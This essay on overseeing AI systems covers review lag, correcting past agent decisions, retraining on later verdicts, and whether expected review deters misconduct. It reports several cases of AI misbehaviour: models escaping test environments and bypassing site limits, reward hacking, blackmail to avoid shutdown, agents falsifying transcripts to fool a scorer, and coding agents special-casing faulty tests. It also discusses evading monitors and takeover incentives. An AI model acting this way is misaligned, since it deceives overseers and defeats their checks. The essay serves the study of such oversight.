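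Most AI decisions are less dramatic, and the difficulty with them is their number. Suppose an AI system makes 5,000 decisions a day and 2% are wrong. If reviewers discover the problem after 60 days, the number of wrong decisions to trace is

5,000 × 0.02 × 60 = 6,000

A review lag of one week would have left 700 wrong decisions instead of 6,000. Reviewers also have to find the 6,000 among 294,000 correct decisions before anyone can fix them.

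Other decisions may depend on a wrong one. Suppose an agent records a supplier's bank details incorrectly in March. A second agent pays three invoices using those details, and a third uses the payments to forecast the company's spending. After the bank details are corrected in May, someone still has to recover the three payments and redo the forecast.

With a record of what relied on each decision, a reviewer can start from the bank details and follow the links forward, instead of searching everything the company did after March for anything that might have used them. An ordinary transcript shows what an agent read before it acted, but not who used its output afterward. A system can record those later uses by giving each output an identifier and logging it whenever another agent or person uses the output. The links don't extend beyond the organization, however. Philadelphia's police could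 find the false tip only because their own site had kept it.

Even with good links, the work grows quickly. If two later decisions relied on each of the 6,000 wrong ones, there could be another 12,000 to check. Some will be fine, because the wrong information made no difference to them. It makes sense to start with decisions that are still causing harm or will soon be irreversible, such as a payment the bank will recall only for a limited time.

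Reversing decisions automatically would create new mistakes. Suppose 6,000 of 300,000 decisions were wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 1% of the correct ones. It would flag 4,800 wrong decisions and 2,940 correct ones, so about 38% of the reversals would be errors. Many of these errors would affect people who had since made plans based on the original, correct decision. A person should therefore check a flagged decision before it is reversed, at least where someone depends on it.

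### Restricting and retraining the system

Taking away the access that made a mistake possible is the quickest way to stop a system from repeating it. After its July review, Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In October, after finding the less serious cases on real websites, it cut off live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

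Restrictions don't change how the model would behave if it regained access. They also make some tests less informative, because investigators can't observe how a model treats real websites if it only has access to simulated ones. Retirement can leave investigators with no model to rerun, as happened with HPIM.

Retraining can change the behavior itself, and it is far easier when the review lag is short. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed signs of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task properly. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, changed the training tasks and resumed training. This set training back three days. If Anthropic had found the problem months later, it would have had to discard much more work or try to train the behavior out of a finished model.

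After a long lag, the model at fault may no longer be in use. The January incident that Anthropic discovered in August involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Anthropic had studied this incident less closely than the others, partly because it had found the incident so recently and partly because it had trained that version on a substantially different mix of tasks. Retraining a model that is no longer in use would help nobody, but the finding was still useful to the organization the model had attacked and as a test case for newer models.

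### Using later verdicts as training labels

Developers train models partly on *labels*, which are judgments of whether an answer or action was good. A supervisor who can't judge a decision can't label it correctly, but a later reviewer may be able to.

Suppose an agent writes encryption code in March. Its supervisor knows little about encryption and approves the code because it runs. In September, a stronger model finds that the code reuses a number that should be different every time, which makes the encryption easy to break. The developer takes the original request, changes the code's label from "approved" to "unsafe", adds a corrected version, and trains the agent on the result. The developer could also use the case to train a live monitor, which might catch the same flaw in later code before it goes into service.

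This is a fair lesson because the flaw was already visible in the code in March. If the agent had instead installed a reputable software package in March that an attacker secretly took over in June, labeling the installation as wrong would teach the agent to distrust packages it had no reason to doubt. The training example should therefore contain only what was available to the agent at the time, and the label should be the best decision given that evidence.

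Some experimental evidence supports training on hindsight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared models trained on people's immediate reactions with models trained on judgments made after seeing how things might turn out. In one setting, a chatbot advised shoppers, who might be pleased with a confident recommendation and find out only later that the product lacked the feature they wanted. Training on immediate reactions encouraged flattery and deception, and training on hindsight reduced them. In a study with human users, the models trained on hindsight were better at helping people achieve their goals, and people were more satisfied with them.

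The consequences in that experiment were simulated, so the researchers didn't have to wait for them. The experiment supports the idea that a judge who sees consequences gives better feedback, but it is weaker evidence that labels are useful when they arrive months later, since the model and its tasks may both have changed by then.

Later verdicts don't cover all decisions equally. Suppose an agent approves or rejects changes to a company's software. Reviewers eventually learn which approved changes caused trouble, but the rejected changes never run, so nobody learns which of them would have been fine. The verdicts therefore identify the agent's mistaken approvals but not its mistaken rejections, and an agent trained on them will probably become too cautious. The company could correct for this by running a random sample of rejected changes in an isolated copy of its system.

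**Reviewers' errors.** If the developer used all 7,740 decisions flagged in the earlier example as labels, 38% of the labels would be wrong. Keeping only decisions that a second reviewer also flags would help a great deal. If that reviewer is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, the two would agree on

6,000 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3,840 wrong decisions

294,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 29 correct ones

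If the developer labeled a decision as wrong only when both reviewers flagged it, fewer than 1% of the labels would be mistaken, but 2,160 wrong decisions would be left out. Those omissions are acceptable for training, which doesn't need every case, but not for repairing harm, because each omitted decision may have harmed someone. The developer should use this strict rule for labels and have people check everything that either reviewer flags. If the reviewers share a misconception, requiring them to agree removes far fewer errors.

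Training on the cases that went wrong may fix little beyond those cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Training on similar dilemmas improved the models' scores on the test dilemmas but not on separate audits. Training a model on a quite different task, advising people on their own ethical dilemmas, cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero. A late verdict may therefore be most useful for revealing a general weakness, which the developer can address with different training material.

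A model trained on verdicts may learn what its judge likes instead of what is right. Before Anthropic rolled back Mythos Preview's training, the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. These rewards came during training, not from later review, but a model could learn in the same way to write records that appeal to a later reviewer.

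The effects can spread well beyond the original tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations afterward, the model attacked outside computer systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. All 80 environments were flawed, which is much worse than a set of labels with a few mistakes, but the experiment is still a good reason to check labels before training on them.

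Later verdicts have one advantage here, because a supervisor who also knows that the code failed is harder to please than one who sees only a confident report. The developer still needs to keep some late findings out of training, because a model trained on a case may pass a test based on that case without having improved in general.

### Correcting the overseers

A late finding is also evidence that the original oversight failed. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added one. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The lower figure is hard to interpret because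 the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic also used the old transcripts to test its safeguards. Its live monitor blocks an action when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets online, then ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably caught the behavior in the incidents. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, would have blocked all three main incidents. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the monitor had to catch when it built it.

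Several other changes corrected mistakes by people. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed and that the exercise can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The July incidents began with a statement that the model had no internet access, which was false and didn't forbid anything. The company is also making warnings harder to dismiss, because its staff had sometimes dismissed correct ones about flawed training environments.

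Overseers should also reconsider what a failed safeguard approved in the past. The PyPI attack, for example, casts doubt on any transcript that Anthropic's offline monitor cleared because the model called its surroundings simulated. Overseers can review only those transcripts again if they recorded the reason for each clearance. If they recorded just "no problem found", they would have to review every cleared transcript.

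## Whether expected review deters misbehavior

Every remedy discussed so far begins after reviewers have found a problem. The prospect of review might also prevent misconduct, if an AI system behaves better because it knows someone may examine its record. Prevention would matter most for irreversible harm.

### The arithmetic of deterrence

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice, in which a person weighs what the crime would bring against the chance and size of the punishment. A simple version of his model, with an allowance for delay, predicts that a penalty will deter misconduct when

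gain < chance of detection × penalty × discount for delay

Suppose cheating would bring an AI a gain of 10, in units of whatever it values, and getting caught would cost it 100. The review takes place after five years, and the AI gives each further year of delay 10% less weight. If the chance of detection is 30%, the expected cost of cheating is

0.30 × 100 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 17.7

The penalty deters cheating if the expected penalty is greater than 10, the gain from cheating. This requires a chance of detection above about 17%. At 15%, the expected penalty is only 8.9, so cheating is still worthwhile.

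The chance of detection has to account for every step between the act and the penalty. Suppose there is an 80% chance that anyone reviews the record, a 75% chance that the reviewers recognize the misconduct, and a 50% chance that the developer then acts on it. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a penalty. Halving the chance that the developer acts on its findings reduces deterrence as much as halving the chance that it finds the misconduct.

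Waiting can strengthen deterrence or weaken it. If today's reviewers had a 5% chance of catching the AI, the expected penalty from an immediate review would be 5, which would not deter it, while the review after five years would. But if the AI gave each year half the weight of the year before, the later penalty would count for only 0.30 × 100 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.9. The economist Nan Zhao analyzes a similar choice for an employer who can judge a project only after the worker has finished it. Deferring payment lets the employer evaluate the project more precisely, but it is costly if the worker is less patient than the employer.

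This model treats misconduct as all or nothing. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent also chooses how much to gain by cheating, and the chance of detection rises faster and faster as the gain gets bigger. The paper proves that the more heavily detection weighs on the agent, the less it chooses to gain. As an illustration, suppose the gain r can be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of detection is r², and getting caught costs λ. The agent then maximizes

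r − λr²

and the best choice is r = 1/(2λ). If getting caught costs 1, the agent takes a gain of 0.5 and has a 25% chance of getting caught. If it costs 2, the agent takes 0.25 and has about a 6% chance. Doubling the cost halves the cheating but cuts detections by three-quarters, so a developer that only counted detections would overestimate the improvement.

According to the same paper, an audit doesn't deter cheats that fool both the original check and the audit, because it adds no risk of getting caught. For the cheats that passed the paper's audit, rerunning the work gave a score that typically differed by only 0.01 from the one the agent had seen. To deter such cheats, a later review has to examine something the original check didn't.

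### What an AI would have to know and care about

These calculations assume that the AI knows a review may take place and expects the review to find what the AI did. They also assume that it cares about something that happens after its task ends, and that it believes the developer will carry out the penalty.

A developer can tell an AI about the review by adding a sentence to its instructions, but making it care about the result may be much harder. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* discusses "myopic fitness-seekers", models that care only about doing well in ways that people can verify soon after the model answers. Such a model gives no weight to delayed penalties, so a later review would not deter it, no matter how likely detection is or whether the model believes the threat.

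Redwood's proposal for getting long-range forecasts from these models suggests a partial remedy. The developer asks the model to predict what it will predict at the next step, and rewards it according to that next prediction. Only the last step uses the true outcome, so the developer doesn't have to wait years to reward the first forecast. A developer could try the same with review by rewarding an agent today according to a prediction of the eventual verdict, replacing that prediction with a new one next month, and so on. The agent would then face a consequence soon after acting. But the final review would still have to take place, because otherwise the predictions would never be checked against the truth.

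A model with long-term goals is easier to deter, but it also has more reason to seek power, which is useful for almost any such goal. If a developer can influence the model by promising it something in 2031, a hostile government may be able to do the same. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that models that can be satisfied with few resources might respond to incentives from outsiders who have never broken into the AI project.

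Later review also can't deter an AI that expects to be in charge by the time of the review. Suppose an AI is 99% confident that it can seize control of its developer's systems and stop anyone from punishing it. If success is worth 10 to the AI, its expected gain is 9.9, and the penalty applies only in the 1% of cases where it fails. Even a certain and immediate penalty for failure would have to exceed 990 to deter the attempt. Expected review can therefore add to the security measures that make a takeover unlikely to succeed, but can't replace them.

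### Punishment or reward

It isn't obvious what the penalty for misbehavior would be. A developer can retrain, restrict or retire a model, but it would often do this anyway for safety. Carlsmith distinguishes such measures from punishment, by which he means doing something mainly because the AI doesn't want it. He is very wary of punishment because AIs may have moral status, and he finds it disturbing to create such beings, give them no fair way to refuse the work, and then threaten them. He also thinks threats between powerful agents are one of the worst ways the future could go wrong, because each side commits itself to harming the other even when this serves no other purpose.

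He is more open to withholding a reward. In his analogy, refusing to pay a thieving plumber is quite different from trying to hurt the plumber.

Penalties may also teach an AI to hide misbehavior. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI called Alex whose developers repeatedly catch it misbehaving, train against the behavior and carry on. Each round produces a version that is more patient or harder to catch. Eventually the developers see no misbehavior, and Alex becomes confident enough to take over. The essay recommends finding out what the AI wants and providing it where this takes few resources. If the AI believes the offer, it has a reason to be honest about its preferences.

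Rewarding AIs for cooperating requires distinguishing those that cooperated from those that only seemed to. Carlsmith therefore suggests judging this later, with better tools. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying AIs after people have solved alignment and become rich enough to easily afford both the checking and the payment. The essay argues its case strongly to provoke disagreement.

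Ordinary training rewards can't do this, because the developer has to know at the time which behavior to reward. They also wouldn't work for getting models to admit to hidden goals. As the essay points out, training models to say "I'm misaligned" would teach them to say it whether or not it was true.

The essay gives a formula for when a misaligned AI would do better to cooperate:

value of payment × chance that humans win > (value of takeover − value of payment) × chance that defecting makes humans lose

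Suppose an AI values a takeover by AIs at 100, the payment at 20, and getting neither at 0. Humans have a 70% chance of winning if the AI defects and an 80% chance if it cooperates. Using 70% as the chance that humans win, the left side is 20 × 0.7 = 14 and the right side is 80 × 0.1 = 8, so the AI should cooperate. If its cooperation would instead raise the chance to 90%, the right side would be 80 × 0.2 = 16, and it should defect. The same payment is therefore least likely to persuade the AIs whose cooperation would most improve humans' chance of winning.

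The offer also depends on how accurate the later review is. In the first case, the AI can expect 36 from cooperating (20 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2) and 30 from defecting (100 × 0.3). But suppose reviewers would mistake half of all defectors for cooperators and pay them too. Defecting would then be worth

30 + 20 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 37

and the promise would no longer work.

Some rewards don't require telling cooperative AIs from uncooperative ones. Carlsmith gives the example of legal protections for every AI. These would still give AIs a reason to cooperate, because the protections would probably lapse if an AI overthrew the legal order that granted them.

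Choosing a reward is difficult when nobody knows what the AI wants. Carlsmith suggests offering something useful for many purposes, such as time on an isolated group of computers, as long as the AI can't use it to do harm. The developer could also save a copy of the AI, work out its motives with later tools and reward it then. Short-term rewards take fewer resources and are easier to guarantee, but long-term ones appeal more directly to the goals that might lead an AI to seek power.

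Carlsmith is most optimistic about AIs that are too weak to take over on their own, and about goals that a modest reward can satisfy. An AI that could easily overpower people could take the reward, and much more, without their help.

### Whether an AI could believe the promise

Once humans had won, they would gain little by paying AIs that had already helped them. The compensation essay concedes that robust promises are hard to make, that people might not want to spend resources on something as pointless to them as paperclips, and that the people who made the promise might no longer be in power.

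Its main reply is that payment would cost such a rich civilization very little, and that people would be morally obliged to make it. If the transition took only a few decades, many of those who made the promise would still be alive to keep it. Developers could make the promise more believable now by setting money aside, publishing their commitments where AIs will read them, and promptly rewarding any AI that admits to being misaligned.

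These are reasons to think people might pay, but an AI would still have to allow for the chance that they won't. If the AI in the example thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their promise, the payment is worth 10 to it instead of 20. The two sides of the formula become 7 and 9, so it should defect.

If a developer intends to reward an advanced AI, Carlsmith thinks the AI will probably be able to tell, because it will be good at working out the truth. But developers control most of what a model sees, and they often deceive models in tests. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers offered to deploy a model as thanks for revealing its true goal, and Carlsmith believes they did not follow through. He suggests that developers set up a special channel for communicating with models and never lie in it.

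Preserving weights is one promise that outsiders could check today. A developer can't reward a model in 2040 if it has deleted the model, and outsiders can't currently tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to preserve its own. To make this checkable, a developer could divide the weights into blocks, build a Merkle tree over them and publish the root. From time to time, an auditor would ask for randomly chosen blocks and check them against the root. If the developer had lost 1% of the blocks, the chance that a request for 300 would reveal the loss is

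1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

More elaborate proofs can do this without revealing any of the weights. Storing a model of several terabytes costs perhaps a few hundred dollars a year. But a developer could register and preserve a file full of zeros instead, so someone independent has to confirm at the start that the file is the real model. Like sealing old logs, preserving the weights keeps a future reward possible but doesn't commit anyone to provide one.

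### What the Hugging Face agents did

The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts. In their test, an agent had to break into a target program through a specified flaw and submit secret text, called a flag, as proof. The agents found a way to generate the flag without breaking in, but they believed, wrongly according to METR, that the scorer would fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

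Expecting a check did not deter the agents METR studied from misbehaving. At least 20% of them showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, and some went on to falsify tool results. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and more than 15% of the assignments it gave them were about manipulating transcripts.

The deterrence model helps explain this. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed. They would fail if they were honest or if the scorer caught them cheating, so getting caught was no worse than being honest. Agents that had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to see expected to fail whatever they did. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments by arguing that they had no score left to lose.

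A developer could create the same problem by retiring models for any violation, however small. A model that had already broken a minor rule, and expected reviewers to find out, would have nothing more to lose by breaking a serious one.

The episode is a warning that expected review can lead to tampering, but it did not test later review by people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the scorer, not humans. The scorer's verdict would also have been part of the task, so even an agent that cared only about its score had a reason to influence it. METR also had no comparison group of agents that did not expect to be checked.

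*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) models the incident mathematically, with the agents' perceived risk of detection as one variable. It considers announcing that cheating will go undetected, but a test that can't detect cheating is much less useful. Another option is to make detection more believable with *honeytokens*, fake data that sets off an alarm when an intruder uses it. The paper cites an argument by Gans that AI agents would be more cautious if honeytokens might exist. A developer could also plant them in its log storage to catch agents that try to tamper with records. But the model assumes that agents know the risk of detection, whereas real agents would usually be unsure whether there were any honeytokens.

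### Experiments with announced review

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues gave a model a simulated trading job in which it might deceive its users, and varied its perceived risk of getting caught. In two studies from late 2026, researchers told agents that someone would examine their work after the task, which is closer to later review.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 coding tasks with faulty tests that no correct solution could pass, so a program could pass only by cheating. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, each time by writing code that made an exception for the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the model's instructions and reran the same tasks.

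In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the written specification. In half of the runs, the instructions said that a human auditor would review every file change after the task.

| Study | Model | What the added sentence said | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 37% | 13% |
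| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | A person will review the work | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | The session is recorded | 37% | 10% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Do not make exceptions for tests | 37% | 2% |
| Ozer and Nti | Kimi K3 | A human auditor will review file changes | 95% | 43% |
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | A human auditor will review file changes | 97% | 75% |
| Ozer and Nti | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A human auditor will review file changes | 67% | 63% |
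| Ozer and Nti | Qwen3.7-Plus | A human auditor will review file changes | 68% | 70% |
| Ozer and Nti | Gemini 3.6 Flash | A human auditor will review file changes | 100% | 100% |

The effect on Sonnet was large, and it appeared again when Ghosh repeated the comparison between no notice and a notice of recording. Sonnet cheated on 24 of 60 tasks without the notice and on six with it. None of the added sentences noticeably reduced Sonnet's success on ordinary tasks.

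Ozer and Nti's results are more mixed. Their main planned test, which combined five models, narrowly missed statistical significance. They looked at the models separately only afterwards, and added Kimi and Gemini after the planned runs had finished. Still, Kimi's drop from 57 cheating runs in 60 to 26 is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in this study, with or without an auditor. Sonnet may have behaved better here than in Ghosh's tasks because Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification.

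It is less clear whether fear of detection caused the improvement. The sentence that worked best for Ghosh stated a rule and didn't mention a reviewer. Ozer and Nti also told agents that the specification took priority over a test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. With this instruction, none of their seven models cheated in any of 280 runs. A notice of review may therefore work partly by reminding the model that cheating is unwelcome. Ghosh says the data can't separate this effect from the effect of expecting to get caught.

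Another of Ghosh's experiments gives some support to the reminder explanation. Ghosh told Sonnet that its session was recorded, but that it could also run commands in a private tool, which nobody recorded or reviewed. If Sonnet had been avoiding only detection, it could have moved its cheating to the private tool. It cheated on four of 60 tasks and wrote none of those cheats with the private tool. The experiment was large enough to rule out a return to the original rate of cheating, but it could have missed a smaller shift. The tool was in fact recorded, and deceiving models in this way could make it harder for them to believe a genuine promise.

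Expecting a reviewer can change a model's reasoning without improving its behavior. When the notice mentioned an auditor, DeepSeek considered getting caught in 53% of its cheating runs, up from 18%, and Qwen did in 62%, up from 17%. Neither model cheated noticeably less. In one run, Qwen edited a test file it had been told not to touch, reasoning that a human auditor should understand why the fix was necessary. A model that expects a sympathetic reviewer may prepare an excuse instead of following the rule.

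Models' answers about deterrence are also poor predictors of whether it works on them. Ozer and Nti had earlier asked the models about hypothetical shortcuts. Answers from DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes gave the risk of getting caught as the main reason to refuse, but the notice had no clear effect on those models. GPT-5.6's answers never gave that reason, yet the notice did affect its behavior.

Other studies found that awareness of scrutiny does not reliably prevent misbehavior. In *CheatBench* (2026), agents that suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less than others, and explicit reminders to work honestly reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) reports that several frontier models broke explicit rules and got around surveillance when their goal was impossible.

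A warning that arrives partway through a task may come too late to deter cheating. In a larger set of runs by three Claude models, some with a notice of AI review and some without, Ghosh counted 55 cheats. Half of them occurred by the model's fourth turn, and 16 occurred before the model had run any tests.

None of these experiments tested a long delay before review. The announced reviews would presumably have followed soon after the task, and neither Ghosh nor Ozer and Nti told the agents what would happen if a reviewer found cheating. A better test would keep the rules the same and vary the delay, the quality of the reviewers and the consequence. If a model cheated as rarely with review due in ten years as with review due tomorrow, it would probably be responding to the reminder rather than weighing the penalty.

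### Comparison with people

People seem to respond more to the certainty of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment, a finding Ozer and Nti cite from Nagin (2013). Becker's formula instead treats the two as interchangeable, so a 30% chance of losing 100 has the same expected loss as a 3% chance of losing 1,000. If certainty also matters more to AIs, developers should put their effort into better searches rather than harsher consequences.

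In a randomized experiment, Kleven and colleagues (2011) found that Danish taxpayers declared more income after receiving letters that threatened an audit. The letters affected only income that people reported themselves, not income that employers or banks had already reported to the tax authority, where there was very little evasion to deter. An independent record of an agent's actions may likewise do more to prevent false reports than a warning about review.

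Stored Olympic doping samples are a closer parallel to an archive of AI transcripts. Laboratories have retested old samples with methods that did not exist during the Games, and some athletes have lost medals years after winning them. The possibility of a retest evidently did not deter those athletes. Nobody knows how many others it deterred, because athletes who decided not to dope leave no positive samples.

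The comparison with people fails in two important ways. A taxpayer or an athlete is still around when the penalty arrives and has money or a reputation to lose, while an agent's run may have ended years earlier. A developer can also run many copies of the same model, so catching one reveals something about all of them. Suppose a model would cheat in the same way in 1,000 runs, and reviewers have an independent 1% chance of catching it in each. The chance that they catch it at least once is

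1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%

One detection could be enough for the developer to retrain or retire the model, and reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one copy. That matters to a model that cares what happens to all its copies. But if the model cares only about its current run, its chance of being caught in that run is still 1%, and the penalty will probably come after the run has ended.
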